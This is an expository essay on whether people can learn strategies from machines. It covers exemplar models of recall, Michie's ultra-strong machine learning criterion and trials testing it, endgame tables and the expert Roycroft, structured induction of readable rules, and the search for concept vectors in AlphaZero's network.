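Medin and Schaffer's theory can be written as a short calculation. Compare the new case with a stored example feature by feature, and multiply the similarity by some number between 0 and 1 for every feature that differs. If S is the total similarity to stored positions where the sacrifice worked and F is the total for those where it failed, then

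chance of choosing the sacrifice = S / (S + F).

A player has stored two positions, one with Black's pawn on h6, where a queen sacrifice works, and one with the pawn on h7, where it fails. A new position is identical to the first except that the pawn is on h7, and it differs from the second in two features that don't matter. If each difference multiplies the similarity by 0.2, the new position has a similarity of 0.2 to the first and 0.04 to the second. The player will wrongly sacrifice the queen with a probability of 0.2/0.24, or 83%.

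But some differences can count more than others. Robert Nosofsky, who extended the theory in the 1980s, gave each feature a weight that depends on how much attention the person pays to it. If the player has learned to watch the pawn, a difference in its position might multiply the similarity by 0.01 instead of 0.2. The similarities are then 0.01 and 0.04, and the chance of the mistaken sacrifice falls to 20%. The player has stored the same two positions but now usually makes the right choice.

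Recall by resemblance is therefore harder to distinguish from understanding than Block's table is. A player whose attention follows the solution geometry has learned something about what the right choice depends on, even though they still work by comparing examples. Freeborn takes a similar view of chess grandmasters. He cites research that attributes their strength to recognising patterns, and he regards this skill as *tacit* understanding, which a person cannot fully put into words.

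Comparing examples still differs from knowing why the sacrifice works. A player who knows how it works can tell, without stored examples, that the pawn's square stops mattering for this purpose once White has no queen to sacrifice. A player who compares examples using the same weights in every position needs stored examples without queens to discover this.

Freeborn describes a related dispute in machine learning about whether networks *interpolate*, filling in between the examples they have seen, or *extrapolate* beyond them. He cites an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It gave the right answer for other even numbers nearby and nonsense for odd ones. Other researchers have pointed out that when examples have more than about a hundred features, almost every new case lies outside the range of the old ones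 in a strict geometric sense. François Chollet replies that the cases may still lie close together if we measure only the features that matter.

Chess and Go positions have many features too, so a position the player has never seen can easily look familiar. Leaving studied positions out of the test prevents the player from answering by exact recall. To prevent answers based on resemblance to a studied position, the tester also needs to know which positions the player is likely to find similar.

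### Four hard cases

Some players have reliable intuitions that they can't explain. A Go professional, for example, might consistently find good moves in unfamiliar positions but say only that they "feel right". On Hills's account, this player does not fully understand why the moves are good, because she requires, among other abilities, that a person can explain the reasons in their own words. Freeborn would credit this player with more understanding. He compares such skills to a physicist's ability to catch a ball, which depends on an internal model of how balls move but not on solving Newton's equations.

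In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, Khalifa takes a position between the two. He accepts the philosopher Peter Lipton's claim that people can understand things without an explanation, but says we should judge such understanding by how well it replicates what a good explanation would provide. That is a sensible standard for the Go player. A good explanation would distinguish the positions where the move works from those where it doesn't, so the silent player should be able to distinguish them too. A player who can do this has internalised the strategy. Freeborn adds that the physicist would probably miss the ball on the moon, and the Go player's intuition may similarly fail when the game changes in a way that an explanation could have covered.

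The commentator who explains moves well but plays badly presents the opposite problem. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, argues that we can assess understanding in two independent ways, by how accurately a person represents something and by what the representation enables them to do. A commentator may represent the machine's strategy accurately but be able to do little with it. Before concluding this, a tester should hide the machine's choice and ask the commentator which of two moves is right.

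If the commentator can do that as well, he may know what a good move depends on but overlook a simple capture when the clock is running. He would then choose well with more time, and could reasonably be said to have internalised the strategy for slow games but not for fast ones. If extra time doesn't help, he has learned how to talk about the strategy but can't use it.

A student who has memorised a correct general rule is harder to classify, because the rule may produce the right choice in every situation. In noughts and crosses, the student might know MIPlain's two-pairs rule by heart. This is not memorisation in the sense used here, since the student has stored a rule and no outputs. But the rule is useful only if the student can find the pairs, and a student who can recite it but cannot spot a pair has learned only its wording. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*,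 argues that grasping a property roughly means being able to recognise instances of it, and that a person needs to grasp an explanation to understand anything by means of it.

A student who can spot pairs will choose well on new boards, and has internalised the strategy as far as the ordinary game goes. The student may still not know why two pairs are enough. One test is to let the opponent, just once, mark two squares in a single turn. Two pairs then no longer guarantee a win, because the opponent can block both, and only a student who knows the reason for the rule will see this. Freeborn describes a similar case in the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict the motions of the planets from the rule that they move in ellipses, but he had to accept that rule as a basic fact. Newton later derived it from the law of gravity. Freeborn says that Kepler understood the orbits and that Newton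 understood them better, and the same seems true of the student who can only apply the rule and the student who knows the reason for it.

In the last case, an expert makes the machine's move for a different reason. In the bishop puzzle, the DeepMind researchers explained the value of the provoked pawn move by a later queen sacrifice, while the grandmaster explained it by Black's plan to advance the f-pawn. Hills holds that a person who understands why something is so must be right about the reason. On her view, if only the researchers' explanation is correct, the grandmaster doesn't understand why the move is good.

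*Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023) rejects that requirement and argues that a person's representation need not be accurate, as long as the person can manipulate it to serve the interests that matter in the context. A useful but mistaken reason might then be good enough for a player who wants to win.

The two views lead to different verdicts on the grandmaster, but a tester can learn something without choosing between them, because the two reasons imply different moves in some positions. If the queens have already left the board, the researchers' reason for provoking the pawn largely disappears, while the grandmaster's remains. If Black cannot advance the f-pawn anyway, the grandmaster's reason loses much of its force, but the sacrifice may still work. A researcher could compare the machine's evaluations in such positions to find out which effect matters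 more. Asking the grandmaster to choose a move in them could show whether his different reason leads him to worse moves. Both effects may matter, in which case each explanation was correct but incomplete. If the grandmaster's reason leads to good moves throughout the range of situations, he has a sound strategy, whether or not it is the machine's.

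## Testing people on new cases after they study a machine's rule

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed that researchers should judge learning programs partly by how much people can learn from them. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets out his three criteria. A program meets the *weak* criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. It meets the *strong* criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as a list of if-then rules. It meets the *ultra-strong* criterion if people who study those rules perform better than people who study only the program's training data.

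AlphaZero meets the weak criterion but fails the strong one because it produces no written rules. ID3's decision trees for chess endings met the strong criterion, but they were so hard to follow that they would probably have failed the ultra-strong one.

Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to test a program against the ultra-strong criterion. They attributed this to the lack of a way to measure whether people comprehend a program, and they found one in school reading tests. A child reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which require inferring something the passage doesn't state. A program can replace the passage. For example, suppose that X is p to Y if X is q to some Z and Z is q to Y, and that "q" means "father or mother". A reader is told that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and is asked whether John is p to Harry. The answer is yes,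 and the reader can work it out without noticing that "p" means "grandparent".

### The two-group measure

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, write the test for an explanatory effect as

E_ex(D, H, M(E)) = τ_ex(D, H₂, M(E)) − τ_h(D, H₁, E).

- D is the task, a function that gives the right answer for every case.
- E is a set of examples, each consisting of a case and its right answer.
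- M is the machine, and M(E) is what it gives people after learning from the examples, such as a rule or an explanation.
- H is the population, and H₁ and H₂ are separate groups drawn from it at random.
- τ_h is the average score of H₁ after a brief study of the examples.
- τ_ex is the average score of H₂ after a brief study of the machine's explanation.

Both groups answer new cases drawn at random, and neither can look back at what it studied. In practice, the group given the explanation usually sees the examples too.

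In an invented trial, ten people choose a move in each of 20 new positions. The five who studied only examples get 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 right, an average of 11, or 55%. The five who studied the explanation get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 right, an average of 14, or 70%. The explanatory effect is the difference, 15 percentage points.

A positive effect is necessary for ultra-strong machine learning but not sufficient, because one group may have happened to contain better players. There are 252 ways to divide these ten scores into two groups of five, and only 5 of them give the second group a lead at least this large. If the explanation made no difference, such a lead would occur by chance about one time in 50. Researchers call this probability, 0.02, a *p-value*, and usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

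The formula does not require the machine to produce written rules, so researchers could use it to test a network like AlphaZero by having people study its moves and lines of play.

### A rule that students could apply but not find

Muggleton and colleagues first tested how well people comprehend programs in general. They gave 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück four programs that defined family relations, with seven questions about each. Students who could name the relation correctly also answered more questions correctly. Recognising the relation may have helped them answer, or the same students may have been better at both tasks. The researchers asked some students to name the relation before answering any questions, and this did not raise their scores, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

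In a second experiment, the researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a relation in an invented chemistry. A rule-learning program called Metagol found the rule from a few positive and negative examples. Of the 22 students who saw the same examples, 13 tried to write down the rule and only one succeeded. The researchers left this student out of the averages. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of new questions, then 5.24 on an equivalent test after studying Metagol's rules. A separate group of 21 students, who had done an unrelated task instead of looking for the rule, averaged 4.33 after studying Metagol's rules.

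The two-group measure is the second group's score minus the first group's score before it saw the rules. This gives an effect of 4.33 − 1.76 = 2.57 questions, or 37 percentage points. Including the student who found the rule and got full marks would raise the first group's average to about 2.0 and reduce the effect to 2.3 questions.

Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those five would give about 2.5 correct answers. The first group scored less than that, probably because many students answered "don't know". Some of the improvement may therefore have come from students being more willing to answer, but 4.33 and 5.24 are both well above the score expected from guessing.

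It is less clear whether the students had to remember the rules. In the family relations experiment, Muggleton and colleagues showed the program again on the page with the first question, and they say they presented the rules in the chemistry experiment in an analogous way. If the rules were still on the screen, the scores show that students could apply a written rule but not that they remembered it.

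### Explanations that helped and harmed

Ai and colleagues ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. The participants were undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. The researchers think the adults already knew the game too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

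They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. The two games have the same structure, but three of the eight winning lines have become islands and the other five have become resources, so a player can no longer see them as lines.

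Participants first chose moves in 15 positions. They could win five of these in one move, five in two moves and five in three. They then trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves each time and finding out which was right. One group also received explanations in words and pictures that the researchers adapted from MIPlain's rules. For a two-move win, the explanation might be that the right move gives the player two pairs and the opponent none, while the wrong one gives too few pairs. Afterwards, both groups chose moves in another 15 positions.

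Ai and colleagues analysed the results of 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose first scores were close to the average. The explanations made no difference to one-move wins. On two-move wins, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028). On three-move wins, the two groups started level, but the scores of the group with explanations fell after training (p = 0.005).

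Because the researchers compared three kinds of position, they had three chances of finding a difference by luck. A common correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by three, which gives about 0.017. The harm is statistically significant at this stricter threshold, but the benefit is not.

The positions in the second test were also rotated or flipped versions of those in the first. Both groups had seen the first set, so this can't explain a difference between the groups, but it means the trial did not use the new random cases that the formal definition requires.

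Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to the length of the rule. The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses when written out in full, and people who learn only part of it may make mistakes by following that part. Participants recruited online rarely covered more than two parts of the rule when describing their strategy for these positions, and a small group of students rarely covered more than four. These results are consistent with the cognitive window, the proposed limits on a rule's size and the work needed to apply it. But the researchers used these descriptions to estimate how many clauses people can take in, so the trial was not an independent test of the window.

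The researchers graded the descriptions from 0 to 4. "This move gives me a pair" earned a 1, while a 4 required a reason, such as that the opponent can block only one of two pairs. Among people recruited online, only 2 of 37 descriptions of two-move wins reached grade 3 or higher in the group with explanations, and 1 of 33 in the group without. No description of a three-move win reached grade 3, but participants had chosen the right move in about half of the three-move positions they described. Their share across all three-move positions was probably higher, because the researchers asked mainly about moves that were wrong or slow. Many people could therefore choose a good move but not describe the strategy behind it well.

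### Teaching one task to improve another

A long rule may be easier to learn in parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes a trial with two computing tasks, merging two ordered lists into one and sorting a list. Merging helps with sorting because a person can split a list in half, sort each half and merge the results.

The trial had four conditions. People learned either merging or sorting first, and in each order they learned merging either with or without explanations based on a machine's rules. One hypothesis was that explanations of merging would improve people's sorting. If A and B are the sorting scores with and without explanations when merging comes first, and C and D are the corresponding scores when sorting comes first, the hypothesis is

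(A − B) + (C − D) > 0.

The sum can be positive even if the explanations lower scores in one order. If they raised sorting scores by 15 points when merging came first and lowered them by 5 points when sorting came first, the sum would be 10. The two differences are more informative separately, especially since people who learn sorting first have no explanation of merging to use while learning to sort.

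Ai, Langer and colleagues count this trial as a demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, along with the chemistry experiment and the Island Game. The trial's design also makes memorisation less useful, because memorised answers to many merging problems would help little in sorting a new list. Someone who understood how merging works could use it as a step in the sorting.

### Explanations written by language models

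In the earlier trials, researchers had to prepare templates by hand to turn a program's rules into readable explanations. Ai, Langer and colleagues tried to automate this with language models. Participants had to choose the most informative first test for finding the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit.

A rule learner called Hopper learned to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. If p is the share of possible faults in the smaller of the two groups, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

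−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information. A split of two and six gives 0.81 bits, and a split of one and seven gives 0.54. The researchers rescaled these values so that the best test available in each problem scored 1 and a test that gave no information scored 0. A participant who chose the second-best test therefore lost only a little, which right-or-wrong scoring would not have shown.

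Two language models trained on computer code described Hopper's program in plain English, and a third combined their descriptions into one explanation. Three models acting as judges rated explanations produced this way above the handmade templates from the earlier trials. But the judges could miss serious errors. An explanation from a simpler version of the system relied on a false assumption about how circuits are connected, yet they gave it scores of 8, 6 and 9. The researchers therefore checked the highest-rated explanations themselves before choosing which to use.

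The researchers recruited 150 people and excluded six who had taken too long over the problems. Of the 144 who remained, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations written by the language models and 42 read short ones written by experts. All trained on circuits and then chose tests in 15 problems. Five were about circuits, five about finding a blockage in a system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works in all three kinds of problem.

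The researchers had *pre-registered* their main analysis, committing to it in advance. It showed no significant difference between the three groups in any domain (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists). The explanations the AI judges rated highly did not measurably help people with the task they had practised or with the two related ones.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit. If the language models' explanations had raised scores by 0.4 standard deviations, a simple comparison of groups of 40 and 62 people would have failed to detect it about half the time. But the results don't support using the judges' ratings to predict what helps people learn.

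In exploratory analyses that they had not pre-registered, Ai and colleagues looked at the 56 participants who had scored higher on the first problem. In this subgroup, people given the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those given no explanations (p = 0.046) and those given the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). The language models' explanations again gave no advantage over learning alone. When the researchers also divided people by reading time, they found similar advantages for the experts' explanations in some smaller subgroups.

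These results are a reason to run another trial, but they don't establish that short explanations work. Researchers who try several ways of dividing participants are more likely to find a difference by chance. Participants also solved the first problem after the training, so a helpful explanation could have moved someone into the higher-scoring subgroup. A new trial should measure ability before anyone reads an explanation.

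The researchers suspect that the language models' explanations failed because they gave readers too much to take in. One explanation introduced four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and an "Optimal Test Finder", before its advice to pick the test that divides the gates most evenly. This reason is plausible, but to test it, researchers would need to compare long and short explanations by the same writer.

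### Why people must take the test without the machine

The formal measure doesn't let people see the study material again, and letting them consult the machine would make even less sense. A classroom experiment shows how misleading scores could be if people could consult the machine. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023.

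KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* describes three groups of students. One practised with ordinary ChatGPT, one with a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and one without AI. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test that followed. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI, but did no better on the test.

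Suppose that students without AI solved 40 of 100 practice problems and averaged 60 points on the test (I made up both figures). Students with ChatGPT would then have solved 59 practice problems and averaged 50 points on the test, while students with the tutor would have solved 91 and averaged 60. A researcher who looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that both versions of ChatGPT helped students learn, and that the tutor helped a great deal.

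Bastani and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, that students try to use the program as a "crutch" and then do worse without it. Students who had used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. Asking people whether they have learned something from a machine is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

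Unlike participants in the trials of ultra-strong machine learning, the students received help with particular problems and were not taught a rule that a machine had learned. A chess player who checks every move with an engine is in a similar position, and only a game or test without the engine can show what the player has learned.

### What a higher score shows

When the group given the explanation scores higher on new cases than the group without it, and neither has notes or a machine, the explanation most likely contained something people could use and had not found in the examples. Judging new cases by their resemblance to remembered examples doesn't easily account for the difference if both groups studied the same examples, because both could do that equally well. The explanation may still have worked by telling people which features to compare.

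Researchers also need to rule out the effects of extra time and attention. In the Osnabrück chemistry experiment, the unrelated task helped balance the two groups' time and effort. In the circuit trial, both groups with explanations also saw highlighted diagrams that the third group did not, so even a clear benefit over learning alone could have come from the highlighting. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the comparison group the same diagrams and a text of the same length without information about the strategy.

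A positive result doesn't show that people know why the rule works. In the invented chemistry, students could apply the rule to new questions even though there was no chemical reason behind it. The rule held only because the researchers had made up the substances and built the examples around it.

The rules for the Island Game have reasons behind them, but a participant who simply counted pairs would score the same on the move test as one who knew why two pairs are enough. Participants could show that they knew the reason only in their written descriptions, and very few of those recruited online did so.

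A trial that shows no benefit is just as easy to misread, because the problem may be the explanation rather than the strategy. The explanations in the circuit trial did not measurably improve people's choices, yet people already use a version of the circuit strategy when they guess a number between 1 and 100 by first asking whether it is above 50. The strategy is therefore clearly human-representable for small problems.

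All four trials taught strategies that people knew long before the machines learned them. Michie's ultra-strong criterion allows this because it compares people who study the machine's rules with people who study only the examples. A machine can therefore meet the criterion even if beginners learn from it only what any expert could have told them. Testing whether experts can learn something new from a machine is harder and requires a strategy they don't already know.

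## An endgame specialist against a perfect database

In 1851, Kling and Horwitz wrote that two bishops could not normally beat a knight when the only other pieces were the kings. Chess players believed this until 1983, when the magazine EG published results from Ken Thompson's table of the ending. The side with the bishops wins from almost every position, though it may need 66 moves. John Roycroft, who edited EG and had suggested the computation, then tried to master the ending himself. He chose it because he thought it too complex for a specialist to master thoroughly without help. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reprints his account, *Expert Against Oracle*.

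An ending like this avoids a weakness of the trials with noughts and crosses and electrical circuits, which taught strategies that people already knew. No book explained how to win with the two bishops, and the one serious study had reached the wrong conclusion. A player who learned to win could hardly have picked up the method from existing human knowledge.

If it contains no programming errors, the table also gives the exact result of every move, while a program like AlphaZero gives only an estimate. Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of only one way to check a table, which was to build another from scratch and compare the two. They set out to do this for Thompson's table of queen against two bishops.

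### What a winning move can cost

Suppose White needs D moves to win from some position if both sides play perfectly. White makes a move, Black gives the best reply, and White now needs D′ moves. The cost of White's move is

1 + D′ − D.

If White was 40 moves from winning and now needs 39, the move wasted no turns. If White still needs 40, it wasted one, and if White now needs 43, it wasted four.

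When Black always gives the best reply, the moves White wastes at each turn add up to the difference between the length of the actual win and the shortest possible one. A player who starts 40 moves from a win and takes 52 has wasted 12. The turn-by-turn record shows whether they were lost through one bad mistake or 12 small ones.

A move that lets Black draw needs separate treatment, because White can no longer force a win and D′ is undefined. A tester can report how often the player's moves kept the win and how much longer those moves made it. The two figures are not fully independent under tournament rules, because the fifty-move limit applies and only a capture restarts the count in this ending. The player who needed 52 moves might therefore have only drawn in a tournament, even though the tester would record a win.

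Counting how often a player chooses the table's move is much less informative. In an invented test of 20 winning positions, one player finds a fastest move in 19 and lets Black draw in the last. A second player finds a fastest move in eight, and in the other 12 plays a move that still wins but takes one turn longer. The first player matches the table 95% of the time and the second 40%, although only the second has kept every win.

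Matching is even less fair when several moves win equally fast and the tester accepts only one of them. Roycroft's version of the table avoided this problem by listing all the fastest moves. But a player with a simple, reliable method will often choose a slower move, and may be right to do so.

Keeping the win does not always show skill, either. If 15 of White's 20 legal moves still win, someone moving at random will keep the win three times in four. The tester can use the table to calculate this chance score for every position and see how far the player exceeds it.

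### Roycroft's preparation and results

Roycroft was a strong player but not a master, and he had studied endgames all his life. He had already passed one such test. Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett had used a table to check his claim to have mastered rook against knight, another ending that people did not fully understand before a computer solved it. He played the winning side without an inferior move.

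In October 1984 Roycroft set out to study the two bishops, in a project that Donald Michie directed at the Turing Institute in Glasgow. In the first part of the experiment, he prepared with very little access to Thompson's table and then played against it. In the second, he had unlimited access and could look up all the fastest moves and the number of moves left to the win for any legal position. The researchers then measured his play again.

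Michie and Hayes-Michie conclude that Roycroft could not master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". His description in EG of one of the longest wins, written a year before the project began, suggests where the difficulty lay. He divided the play into five phases.

| Phase | Approximate length in moves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 12 | White frees a trapped king or bishop |
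| 2 | 14 | White slowly forces the black king out of the centre, and Black adopts the Kling and Horwitz set-up, with the knight diagonally next to a corner square and the king beside it |
| 3 | 8 | White drives the king out of this set-up in such a way that Black cannot rebuild it in any corner |
| 4 | More than 20 | Black struggles for freedom and keeps trying to rebuild the set-up, but ends up at the edge near a corner |
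| 5 | 12 | White wins the knight |

Roycroft could state quite precisely what White must achieve in phase three, because he knew of only four positions in which Black loses the set-up for good. For phase four he could describe what Black wants and where the play ends, but not how White makes progress. He wrote of "excruciating slowness and mystery" and noted that no textbook contained these moves. In *Expert Against Oracle* he concluded that players still lacked the concepts needed for the ending and hoped that people or programs would form them from the table's data.

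His difficulty with phase four also shows how one player can combine memory and understanding. Roycroft could not have memorised much of a table of some 250 million positions. But play in this ending often passes through the Kling and Horwitz set-up, and anyone can memorise four positions that break it. "Partial mastery" could therefore describe a player who wins slowly but reliably from any winning position, or one who plays phase three almost perfectly from memory and then does not know how to continue. Adding up how much his moves delayed the win in each phase would distinguish the two.

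The experiment is weak evidence about experts in general because it had only one subject. Few people knew as much about endgames as Roycroft or cared as much about this one, so his partial success may be close to the best anyone could have managed at the time. But a stronger player with a better eye for tactics might have learned more. His perfect play with rook against knight suggests that the new ending was harder for him, but we can't tell from it how other difficult endings would compare.

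It is also hard to say how much of his skill came from the table. Between the two tests, Roycroft had practice and time to think as well as access to the table, any of which could have improved his play. He also started with some knowledge of the ending, since he had already studied and described a perfect win. Comparing the table with another way of studying, such as practising a second difficult ending without its table, would have helped to separate these effects.

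Roycroft kept learning after the contest. In a letter to other chess experts, he wrote that EG was publishing detailed descriptions of how to win with the two bishops, which he credited to long interaction with Thompson's table. If other players could win by following those descriptions, that would be better evidence than one specialist's score that the strategy is human-representable.

### Thirteen experts and a 71-move win

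The letter invited thirteen masters, analysts and endgame specialists to examine queen against two bishops, an ending that the Turing Institute considered even harder. Each received one perfect win of 71 moves, the longest possible, and Roycroft's account of the five phases as a model. He asked them to describe the main features of the play. Only three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the others, though some may have been busy.

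The three anonymous experts disagree about whether the win has phases and where they fall. One could find no phases, only recurring features such as sudden long queen moves. Another saw breaks after about moves 5, 24 and 60. The third described ten moves to free the white king, 33 to squeeze Black's pieces from both sides and 28 to push them into a corner, with the queen working like a sheepdog.

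They also disagreed about the white king. One thought it did little, and in the sheepdog analogy it was the man who looks on. The expert who saw breaks at moves 5, 24 and 60 insisted that White can't win unless the king advances to help the queen, and explained many of the queen's moves as ways of clearing the king's path.

A single line of play does little to settle such disagreements. It contains 71 outputs but no nearby positions in which a different move would be right, so it shows very little of the solution geometry. One expert wanted to know how White wins if Black moves the king to another square at move 33 or 34, and another asked for more examples of play.

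The most detailed reply came from an expert who recognised every manoeuvre he had noted in the computer's win, but could see no pattern that would help a player find them in the right order. He suspected that there might not be one, and wondered whether the win really had phases or whether people invent them to make a long win easier to grasp. He added that a player needs an organised procedure, not the shortest win. Even invented phases could be useful for this if players who learned them went on to win more often. The Turing Institute asked the experts only for descriptions, so their replies don't show whether any of them could have won the ending.

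### Turning tables into readable rules

Experts found it so hard to extract a method from a table that researchers tried to have a program do part of the work. In *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, Shapiro (1983) studied positions in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion on the a-file, Black has a king and a rook, and White is to move. The task was to decide which of the 209,718 legal positions of this kind White can win.

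Shapiro gave ID3, a program that learns decision trees, 36 basic questions about a position and the correct results. It produced trees that classified every position correctly and averaged about 96 nodes, counting both questions and verdicts. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie calls the smallest tree, which still had 83 nodes, an endgame theory "for Martians".

*Structured induction* divides the problem before the program starts to learn. The researcher shows an expert some positions and asks which questions he would need answered to judge each one. If a computer can answer a question with a short calculation, a programmer writes the calculation. A harder question becomes a subproblem, for which the expert supplies examples and ID3 learns a small tree. The tree above uses this small tree's answer as one of its inputs.

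The result was nine small trees on four levels. In the English version that Michie prints, the tree at the top says that White wins if the black rook can be taken safely. Otherwise White wins only if all of these conditions hold:

- Black has no simple way to delay the pawn's promotion.
- No black piece controls the promotion square.
- White is not in stalemate.
- Black has no good threat of a delayed skewer, an attack on the king that wins the piece behind it once the king moves away.

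Shapiro and his colleagues built most of the rules before they had a table for the ending, so they could later use the table as an independent test. After four weeks and 101 examples, the rules were wrong in 1,918 positions, or about 0.9%. Kopec then supplied further examples, and after another six weeks only 15 errors were left. Shapiro corrected these in under two hours once the table showed where they were.

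Sixty-one training examples were enough to produce the final trees. Without the expert's division into smaller problems, trees learned from the same examples were right only 72% of the time on average, compared with 62% for answering "White wins" every time. The expert's main contribution was therefore to decide which questions belonged together, a grouping that could not be read from the table.

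The small trees are clearly easier to read than one with 96 nodes, but part of the difficulty now lies in answering the questions. A player still has to look ahead to tell whether Black can skewer the king after one or more checks. The rules also show only whether White can win, so the player must find the winning move without them.

Readable rules can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, and a test that marks only the answer would miss this. Shapiro describes two positions in which White is already checkmated. The rules correctly classified both as not won, but the reason given was a delay, caused in one position by the king standing on the promotion square and in the other by check.

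Having a perfect table from the start did not make the rules more readable. Shapiro had one for the simpler ending of king and pawn against king, and he often altered a question just to correct a single wrong result, which made the questions cumbersome and hard to follow. He rated rules built with a table as good for human understanding, and those built from an expert's examples as excellent.

These were his own ratings, and he did not test the rules on learners. He thought that a manual based on them could plainly be useful for teaching. The best evidence for this is that he knew nothing about the rook ending when he began, and by the later stages he could discuss it on equal terms with Kopec, a US national master. But he had spent weeks building the rules, which probably taught him more than reading them would have. Michie reports that endgame specialists who questioned the finished system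 felt that it exceeded their own grasp of the ending, but this does not show whether they learned anything from it.

Structured induction still depends on an expert who can suggest useful questions, and for the two bishops nobody could suggest enough of them. The Turing Institute called a problem an *ultra-complex domain* if it was so difficult that experts had no effective concepts for it and could not construct any. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted programs to invent the missing concepts and then teach them to experts. By the end of 1988 they were still working on the much easier problem of learning from examples whether a position with two kings and a rook is legal. Given two illegal positions with the kings diagonally next to each other, a program called CIGOL proposed a new relation between the squares and prompted the user to name it, and the user chose "adjacent".

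Even here, the more accurate method was harder to read. According to Michie, decision trees that could use the differences between the pieces' coordinates classified about 98% of new positions correctly, but they had 40 to 50 nodes and were hard to follow. CIGOL's rules were short and clear, but the best of five sets classified 91% correctly.

Stephen Muggleton, who wrote CIGOL, also ran a small trial on the two bishops with Roycroft's help. Roycroft commented on several sequences of moves from the start of the 66-move win. Muggleton turned the descriptive phrases in the commentary into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether White can take the knight, and the phrases about actions into four kinds of move. Another learning program then used six sequences in which Black defends well and seven in which Black defends badly to build a five-stage procedure, with a small decision tree for each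 stage. Roycroft found the results intuitively correct. The procedure covers only freeing the trapped bishop, which takes at most 12 moves and which Roycroft could already describe. It does not cover the long fourth phase, where he most needed new concepts.

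## Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

Michie hoped that programs would invent the concepts that Roycroft lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues attempted something similar for chess as a whole in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that seem to be missing from human games, then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn them from examples. The puzzles with the pawn push to g4 and the bishop move to g5 come from this study, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023.

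The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful, meaning that whoever learns it can solve some task, and concise, meaning that it contains nothing irrelevant. They taught the grandmasters by showing them only chess positions and AlphaZero's solutions, without describing the concepts in words.

### Finding a concept vector

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network turns the board into a list of numbers called *activations*. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study of the network, found that researchers could calculate many human chess concepts accurately from these activations, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

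A *concept vector* is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a number that measures how strongly the concept is present.

To find concepts that nobody has labelled, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with a line that it rejected. If a concept was the reason for the choice, it should be more strongly present all the way along the chosen line. They therefore looked for the weights v that

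minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T.

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines, T is the length of the lines, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Minimising the total size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, which keeps the concept concise. The conditions also need a minimum gap between the two sides, or a similar requirement, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would satisfy them all.

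Suppose a network had only three activations and the lines were two moves long. After the first move, the activations in the chosen line exceed those in the rejected line by 2, 1 and 0. After the second, the differences are 2, −1 and 3. If the weighted gap must be at least 1 after each move, the smallest weights that work are 0.5, 0 and 0. The first activation is higher in the chosen line after both moves. The second is higher after the first move but lower after the second, and the third differs only after the second move.

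Sometimes AlphaZero chooses a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece. In those cases, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines with similar evaluations and visit counts, since the choice between them might have been arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off from the chosen line one or more moves later, which reduced the number of vectors that satisfied every condition.

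Even so, there are few conditions compared with the number of weights. One of the two layers the researchers used has 16,384 activations, while five rejected lines of ten moves each would give at most 50 conditions. A vector can meet all of them and still describe only the position it came from, much as a student can invent a reason that fits only one move. A vector that separates the lines also does not prove that AlphaZero used what it represents to choose between them.

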